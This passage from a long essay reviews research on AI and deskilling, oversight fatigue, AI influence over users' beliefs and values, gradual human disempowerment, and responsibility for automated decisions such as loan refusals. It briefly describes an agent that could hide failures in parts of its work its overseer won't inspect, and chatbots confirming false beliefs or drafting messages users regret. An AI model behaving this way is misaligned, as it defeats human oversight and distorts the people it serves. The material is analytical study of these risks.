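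These experiments lasted months at most. To study learning over years, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe who used AI, so he looked for signs in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

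Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a stronger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores there, though the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds exclude people who have AI do their practice for them, but not those who use it to help them practise. His measure of AI-style practice makes this uncertain, because programmers who are simply improving also solve more problems at the first attempt.

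People have gained lasting skills from other tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled customers' chats faster when it broke down than they had before using it. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players, according to Gaessler and Piezunka (2023). The computer took the opponent's place, so the players still had to find their own moves.

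*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of how people use AI at work cannot show whether they are learning. Data from over four million conversations show that skilled professionals use AI heavily, and more often to collaborate than to hand over a whole task. But these people are using skills they already have. The same limit applies to Anthropic's finding that experts delegate more to its coding agent and succeed more often, since most of them presumably became experts without it. The paper also says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

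Nearly all of this research measures skills with a right answer, such as finding an adenoma or passing a quiz. None of it directly tests whether people get worse at judging what an outcome is worth. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that they might. A loan officer learns how much weight to give a family home partly by approving or refusing loans that involve one and seeing what happens to the owners. This is an inference, and it would be hard to test because people disagree about the right answer.

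### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and reaches a stronger conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper and contains no new experiment.

To oversee an agent, a user has to follow its plan, foresee side effects and judge each request for approval as an expert would, while trying to get her own work done. Agents produce more material than anyone can read, and constant requests for approval wear people down until they stop paying attention. The user also has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives herself, so she gradually loses the abilities that oversight depends on. People who learn a job with an agent may never develop them.

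Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may also make the agent worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next user less likely to look closely. If an agent can predict what its overseer won't inspect, it could also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

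They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Their best answer is that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as it works. They also cite developers' accounts of losing concentration, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of essay writing that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people using AI. This is weak evidence of a lasting decline. A brain recording made while someone uses AI may show only that she is working less hard at that moment, as someone using a calculator does.

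Their argument combines two problems that an employer would treat differently. Approval fatigue can set in within an afternoon, and an officer may recover from it overnight. Loss of skill takes longer, and rest does not cure it. There is good evidence for inattention, including the experiments on automation bias, but still none that oversight itself makes experienced people permanently worse. The Norwegian trial found no such loss, though its doctors had far more to do than someone who approves an agent's plans.

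*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) maps the risks that AI agents bring to workplaces. "Capability erosion", or loss of skill, accounts for 21.3% of its risk scenarios, mostly where agents assist workers instead of replacing them. The researchers had a small language model from 2024 generate 8,356 possible risks from descriptions of job tasks, then added 233 real incidents and failures. Workers found a sample of the generated risks plausible, but the 21.3% figure doesn't measure how often workers actually lose skills.

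### Who pays for the practice?

A bank may have good financial reasons to let its officers lose their skills, even if it expects the loss. It saves money as soon as an agent takes over the routine files, while the lost practice harms the bank only when it needs someone who can work without the agent, and by then the manager who made the saving may have left.

Some of the loss also falls on other people. To take invented figures, suppose that letting a trainee work through ordinary applications costs a bank £60,000 more over three years than giving them to an agent, and that her skill is later worth £100,000 to whichever bank employs her. If she has an even chance of moving to a competitor, her first bank can expect to get back only £50,000, so it doesn't train her. Yet training her would leave the banks together £40,000 better off. She could make up the difference by accepting lower pay while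 she learns, as apprentices traditionally have, but not everyone can afford to. Borrowers also lose out if nobody at the bank can recognise a bad refusal.

Surgical robots have already caused a version of this problem in hospitals. As Yao recounts from a 2019 study by Beane, a robot lets the expert surgeon control the whole operation from a console. The surgeon works efficiently with less help, so trainees get less practice even if the hospital never decides to stop training them. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to learn.

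A bank might reply that agents will no longer need reviewers by the time today's trainees would have become senior officers. Agents are improving so fast that this may be right, but if it is wrong, the bank can't quickly reverse its decision. In the illustration, a newcomer who handles every case herself takes twelve periods to reach 0.72, and the experienced colleagues she may need to teach her will be retiring over the same years.

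### Skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few accountants can add long columns of figures in their heads as quickly as their predecessors did, and their clients have not suffered. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened as "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the searching to AI might examine the bowel more completely, or think harder about which growths matter. They consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

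That is a fair reply, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else. Freed attention can go into learning another skill or into seeing more patients. If a bank gives its officer an AI agent and then doubles the number of files she must sign, she loses the time she could have spent learning something new.

The reply works best for calculators, which almost never make a mistake on their own and are always available. An accountant can also check whether a total is plausible without being able to add quickly. The reply fits autopilot less well, though van de Sande and colleagues offer it as another example of skill reallocation. The Polish study team's response, printed after their letter, cites research showing that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, and pilots still need those skills when the autopilot fails.

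Lending is more like flying if the bank relies on the officer to catch the agent's mistakes, because she needs the skill that the agent has taken over. If the bank instead lets the agent decide without review, which can be more accurate, the officer can safely forget how to score an ordinary application. The bank would still need a few people to keep practising so that they could recognise when the agent had begun to fail, perhaps in a recession unlike any in its data.

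Some people may also value a skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the plant to manual. She thought being able to take over mattered to workers' status, and that a job of only monitoring was one of the worst kinds because it was boring but carried a lot of responsibility.

### Keeping skills in use

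The most direct remedy is to make people do some of the work unaided. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI off. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

None of them tests how much practice is enough. In the illustration, an officer has to handle half of all cases unaided to keep half her skill. Few banks would pay for that, though well-chosen cases might preserve more skill. The Polish results are discouraging if AI did cause the fall, because those doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without it. The Japanese doctors also kept working without AI and did not get worse, but the study had no comparison group that stopped practising.

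Unaided practice can also harm the people whose cases are used for it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a patient examined on a practice day might leave with a growth that the AI would have caught. Banks can avoid this problem by having officers practise on old applications. An officer could decide on loans from several years ago without seeing the agent's recommendation, then learn the same day which ones had defaulted. Current applications cannot give her feedback that quickly, though with old ones she would learn little about the businesses the bank had refused.

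Such an exercise is a kind of simulator. Bainbridge wrote that a simple simulator is enough to teach how a plant normally behaves, but that teaching fast reactions requires an accurate and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence. Old loan files also leave out unforeseen problems, because they contain only the frauds and recessions that have already happened.

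Another way to keep reviewers alert is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether they notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss the errors a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Bainbridge objected to artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. A reviewer who expects planted errors may also overturn sound decisions more often.

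Employers can also choose tools that leave part of the work to the learner. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a version of the AI tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. A lending agent could similarly ask a trainee what she makes of the bakery's accounts and then comment on her answer. Results from the less experienced Norwegian doctors suggest that people learn less when a tool shows them the answer. These doctors found more growths while the AI was pointing them out, but without it they did no better than they had at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Tools that make people think may be hard to sell, however, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

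A bank needs to measure unaided skill to know whether its chosen remedy works. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes regular tests with the AI off, so that an employer can calculate how fast unaided performance is changing. For the officer in the illustration, the rate would be about −0.05 per period. The paper tries the measure only in a computer simulation, and its rule that unaided performance should never fall is too strict, since it would have ruled out calculators. A bank could apply the rule only to the people it relies on to catch the agent's mistakes, and let an officer overrule the agent only while she keeps passing the tests.

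## Can people lose influence while they still give the instructions?

A loan officer may pass every test with the AI agent switched off and still have adopted the agent's view of what makes a good loan. This is a problem for the argument from inputs, which lets AI produce new answers as long as the aims come from people. An aim that the officer picked up from the agent is hers only in a weak sense.

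Bengio and colleagues count authenticity as part of autonomy. By their definition, people's values and motives are authentic when they are their own rather than the result of manipulation or deception. Outside influences shape everyone's aims, but a bank's officers used to learn from many colleagues who disagreed with each other, and they may soon all take advice from one system. A slant in that system would push every officer the same way, and the company that runs it could change the slant without telling them.

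### Suggestions that change opinions

AI can change people's opinions while it helps them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. An AI assistant suggested how to continue their sentences, and its suggestions favoured one position. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant had moved towards that position. According to Scientific American, they tended not to think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. Their attitudes still shifted when the researchers warned them before the task or told them about the bias afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who worked on the study, told PsyPost that people now meet such suggestions in email, shared documents and social media.

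*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. A suggestion appears just as the writer is deciding what to say next, so it affects which idea she pursues. She then rewrites it in her tone and adds her own experiences, which makes the AI's framing part of her reasoning. The paper does not prove that this causes opinions to change, and a survey taken straight after writing cannot show whether the change lasts.

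Warnings work better in some settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. Perhaps people easily recognise a chatbot that argues with them as an opponent, while an autocomplete suggestion looks like the rest of their own sentence. Resistance isn't always an improvement, though. ChatGPT also had instructions to stay truthful, so some people who discounted its arguments may have kept a mistaken belief.

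People also accept AI-written text as a statement of their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, a few bullet points or a paragraph. An AI model turned each view into a paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the text only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. Some paragraphs may have needed no editing. But even participants who had given only a rating edited less than 30% of the time, although the AI had supplied all the reasons.

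Small changes in someone's aims could add up if she uses the same adviser for long enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who loses control to a system that only gives advice, because its influence grows as she uses it. The model challenges an older proposal to make powerful AI safe by letting it answer questions but not act.

The bakery's loan shows how this might happen, even with an influence that stays constant. The officer refused the loan at a 10% risk of default because she added £40,000, for the harm of losing the family home, to the bank's loss of £40,000. Suppose she now works with an agent whose memos never mention the home, and the amount she adds falls by 2% each week. It falls by only £800 in the first week, but by the twelfth week it is about £31,400. The average cost of default is then £7,140, which is 10% of the combined £71,400,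 and the average gain is still £7,200, so she approves the same loan. Nobody has overruled her, and she would say, correctly, that she set the amount herself.

The 2% figure is invented, and no experiment described here followed people for twelve weeks. An officer who regularly meets borrowers who have lost their homes might not drift at all.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during eight days in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is a plan to clear a forest for a development. An AI assistant might convince a resident that the forest is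 only scrubland, pressure her into the view that economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Transcripts rarely show what people value, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, which they rated as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the AI may distort | How this happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms or supplies a false picture of reality | It agrees that the government is plotting against the user |
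| Value judgements | The user leaves moral questions to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions that involve her values to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

One AI model discarded conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a second model rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with so few levels.

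Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

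Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. All these figures are probably too low, because users who regret following advice may not return to the conversation to say so, and others may never notice the influence.

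Most of these users invited the influence by asking Claude whether they were in the wrong or what to write next, and they rarely objected to the answer. When Claude influenced what users believed, it usually agreed with something they already suspected instead of making something up. A defender of the argument from inputs could say that these people chose to defer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often harmless, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. In the researchers' view, the harm depends on whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own.

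Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of positive ratings than average, whether the distortion involved beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell well below average when users had clearly acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. People apparently find it easier to notice that they regret a message than that something they believe is false.

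This matters because developers use people's preferences to train AI. Sharma and colleagues took one model used for this training, which predicts the responses people will prefer, and tested it on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the training signal was less harmful than the ratings suggest but did not correct the problem.

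Potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users may have submitted ratings about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

### Advice that helps people find their own aims

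AI advice might also bring people closer to what they really want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write *D* for the choice a person makes and *D\** for the one she would make if she had carefully considered all the information available at the time. The difference,

*ε* = *D* − *D\**,

is her mistake. They want AI to act as a "thought partner" that makes this mistake as small as possible. They call the goal reflective equilibrium, a term they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls.

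Ludwig and colleagues argue that existing ways of influencing choices make poor assumptions about *ε*. Leaving people alone makes sense if *ε* is close to zero. A nudge, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, assumes most people make a mistake in the same direction. A system that recommends what similar customers bought assumes those customers chose well on average. None of these allows for both mistakes and preferences that vary from person to person.

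Ludwig and colleagues' main example is Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme in which employees could discuss their goals with a financial consultant. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% arranged to save more from their next pay rise, and 16% did not increase their savings. A nudge would have pushed all of them the same way. They think AI could give such help far more widely. It could explain confusing credit card terms, predict a person's risk of losing her job, or point out that money already spent on a failing project is no reason to spend more.

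This is still mostly a proposal. A person gave the savings advice, and the credit card example only shows that a language model can rewrite the terms more clearly. The best experimental evidence comes from a trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. Training that included a simulator, in which officers practised interpreting ambiguous situations, reduced their use of non-lethal force by 23%. The trial suggests that software can help people practise making decisions, but it did not test whether software can help them work out their aims.

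Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that they need a way to tell whether someone has reached reflective equilibrium. They suggest giving a small random sample of users new arguments or framings, and counting an unchanged choice as a sign of success. But some of the people in the Claude study who had adopted conspiracy theories also kept their beliefs, so they might well pass this test. A better test would give the same question to advisers with opposite leanings. If an officer reaches the same view about the family home with either adviser, the view is probably her own; otherwise, the adviser is supplying part of the aim.

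The positive ratings in the Claude study are also a problem because a chatbot trained to win immediate approval could learn people's mistakes and amplify them. Ludwig and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to predict behaviour may do the same. A good thought partner must sometimes give answers that people dislike at first, and companies have little reason to sell one if customers prefer to be told they are right.

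### When institutions no longer need people

Even people whose aims are entirely their own could lose influence if institutions stopped responding to those aims. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power.

One argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It is also because these institutions need people in order to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A company needs workers and customers, so it has to offer something to both.

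AI could then replace what people contribute, a little at a time.

| Institution | What it needs from people | How this protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Workers can strike and customers can go elsewhere | AI does the work, and people have less income to spend |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI creates and spreads ideas without human followers |
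| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Governments need cooperation, and officials can refuse orders | AI companies pay the taxes, and AI does the administration and policing |

Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can often ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position, and it also would not need people to staff its police.

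Competition makes it hard to keep decisions with people. If one bank has an officer study every application and its rival uses AI to answer within minutes, the first bank may lose customers, which puts pressure on its managers to replace the officer even if they would prefer not to. States face the same pressure from rival states, especially in defence. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect AI to do soon, leaving fewer trained people to hire if they are wrong.

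Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to protect people from another could move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People are then safe from poverty as long as the government keeps paying, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also use those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

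People could lose influence in this process without any single step being a takeover, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked. Korinek makes a related distinction between direct alignment, where AI achieves its operator's goals, and social alignment, where it serves society's. Elections could also continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In a milder version, people stay rich but have little say over the direction of the economy or the state. In the extreme version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable uses.

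Distorted aims could start this process early. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

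### Would people let it happen?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that states will serve people less if they need them less. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. There is no direct evidence of what happens when almost nobody's work is needed, because no country has yet reached that point.

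Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas in practice people notice changes, argue about what they mean and organise against them. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process, and answer that economic power can be used to weaken political and cultural resistance. But they say much less about how resistance might succeed. Jedlička instead expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

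According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence alone is not enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Bengio and colleagues are also cautious, calling it "highly speculative" that harm to individuals' autonomy could build up until it affects society as a whole.

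### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different forecast. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They divide the process into stages, which *Lab vs. Life* lists as inventing a method, building products with it, persuading people to use them, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit. The later stages depend on people and institutions, so a better model does not speed them up much. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

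Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do and monitoring its work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems. For example, even if a bank's lending agent redesigned itself to be much cleverer, it would still need the bank's permission to make a payment.

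Slow change alone does not answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their scenario is also gradual. A process that takes forty years gives people more time to respond, but competition could still push them out in the end. The real disagreement is about whether people will have to keep control of AI by directing and checking its work. If they do, institutions will still need them, and they will keep the influence that comes from being needed. They may lose that influence if AI can do the directing and checking too.

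The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both parts of the forecast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that people can control AI safely without also making sure that its goals are good. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may well be gradual at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising.

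### What the evidence from 2026 changes

The expectation that AI would spread slowly looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least for the stage of persuading people to use the products. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. These figures are limited evidence about the last stage, because many people can use a chatbot before their employers have reorganised anything around it. The State Bank of India still had managers validate the loans its models underwrote.

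The evidence for the prediction about control is mixed. Users of Anthropic's coding agent still reject many of its plans, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But an automated check has replaced most requests for users to approve single actions, so a machine already does some of the controlling. The remaining human control may also be weaker than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests.

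Kulveit and colleagues' premise that AI can replace human thinking across many kinds of work has more support after a year in which agents began to finish week-long tasks and choose experiments more efficiently than experts. Their premise about competition also has some support. When human review makes a good system less accurate, as the calculations for fact-checking with a newer model suggested, an employer has a reason besides cost to remove the reviewer. But the whole scenario also depends on the premise that institutions serve people less once they need people less. Neither result shows this, and the events of 2026 have barely tested it.

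Narayanan and Kapoor and Kulveit and colleagues all expect AI to automate more tasks, so counting automated tasks will not show whose account is right. Kulveit and colleagues propose some more useful measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people should do more work directing AI as these figures rise, and their interventions should keep changing the results, whereas on Kulveit and colleagues' account that work should shrink or become a formality.

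The best test of the untested premise would be to compare governments that raise most of their revenue from AI companies, as some may come to do, with those that still rely on taxing wages. If the first group remained just as responsive to voters over several elections, that would cast serious doubt on the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Attempts to take decisions back from AI would also be informative. Suppose a bank's AI agent makes a run of bad loans and the bank returns lending decisions to its loan officers. If the bank keeps its customers, competition leaves more room for choice than Kulveit and colleagues think. If it loses customers to faster rivals, or can't find enough officers who still know how to judge an application, then its managers had no practical way to use their right to take back control.

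## Is a person who only approves a decision responsible for it?

When a bank's AI agent wrongly refuses a bakery a loan, the refusal letter may still carry a loan officer's name. She had the right to overrule the agent, but she had eighty files to clear in an eight-hour day. That left six minutes for each file, when a full check might take half an hour.

Someone may deserve blame for the refusal, or have to explain it, pay for it or stop it happening again, and these need not all be the same person. For instance, the officer may have to explain the refusal, while only her managers can change the workload that caused it.

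Lawmakers often require a person to take part in automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and official documents of this kind from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Their drafters hope that a person will catch the machine's mistakes and notice circumstances that a fixed rule ignores. Many also think that respect for human dignity requires a person to make the decision. A person can also give the applicant a hearing and answer to an employer or court afterwards.

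This all assumes that the person can properly review the decision. An officer who has six minutes and doesn't know how the agent reached its answer has formal authority over the loan but very little real authority.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be free to make up her mind and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

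The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control of it. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this delay. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be blamed fairly. He thinks society will not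 give up such machines and so has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

In his view, adding a human reviewer would not close the gap. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. An expert could take responsibility by verifying each diagnosis, but the machine exists because no expert is available. The loan officer's case differs in that her bank could hire more officers.

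Elish (2019) describes a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, and neither could feel through his controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated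 on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

The loan officer's position is closer to that of the safety driver in the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had misclassified Herzberg. Uber's system had also disabled the built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and that the driver might face charges. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

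Vasquez was partly responsible for the crash, because her job was to watch the road and video showed her looking down just before it happened. But other people had decided to disable automatic braking and depend on one person's attention, in the kind of monitoring work where attention is known to fade. Elish objects to accounts that describe the operator's mistake but leave out those decisions.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had months to study the fault before the story became public, and traced it to the manufacturer's software. Elish thinks operators are most likely to be wrongly blamed straight after a well-publicised accident, if they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix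 it.

Matthias worries that nobody is responsible, and Elish worries that the wrong person gets blamed. Both can be true of the same accident. Even when no one clearly had control, people want someone to answer for the harm, and the easiest person to find is the one who was at the wheel or signed the letter.

### The people who chose the system

A common reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. He partly accepts this, allowing that a company might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. But he denies that statistics about a machine's performance are enough to determine who is responsible for a particular error, because nobody can predict from them when the error will happen.

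That is a good defence against blame for one unforeseeable mistake, but a poor defence of the decision to use the system. A bank that lets a 99% accurate agent decide 10,000 applications knows that about 100 of the decisions will be wrong. It accepts those mistakes although it could hire more officers or make appeals easier. The bank owes the baker an explanation and a correction even if it could not have foreseen the bakery's refusal.

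The bank also chose to give its officer eighty files a day, which left her six minutes for each. She is responsible for what she could do in that time, so she deserves blame if she missed an error on the first page. She also deserves some blame if she falsely stated that she had checked the accounts, or never told anyone that the job was impossible. But she does not deserve blame for missing an error that takes half an hour to find. The bank remains answerable for the decision even though she approved it.

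The reply has a practical weakness because "the bank" is a board, a risk department, a team that configured the agent and perhaps an outside supplier that hid a known fault, and each can say that someone else made the important choice. Matthias points out that society already uses insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A similar fund could compensate the baker without settling the argument, but it could not provide an explanation for the refusal or give anyone a reason to prevent the next one. To achieve those things, the law has to make a named organisation accountable, whatever happened inside it.

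### What the law demands of the person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 protects individuals, so it would cover a baker who trades under their own name but not a bakery that is a company.

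The restriction covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. As Green points out, a company that reads the text literally can avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. Regulators have said that token approval does not count, and two court rulings in 2023 made the restriction harder to avoid.

The first ruling came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and noted that the drivers never had a chance to speak to them. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. A bank in Uber's position would need evidence of what its officer did with the file, since her signature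 alone would prove little.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

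The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumers' applications. The CJEU also reasoned that the woman would otherwise get an explanation from neither company. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In effect the judges looked for real authority and ignored formal authority. They gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that departs from it in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether the score counts as an automated decision.

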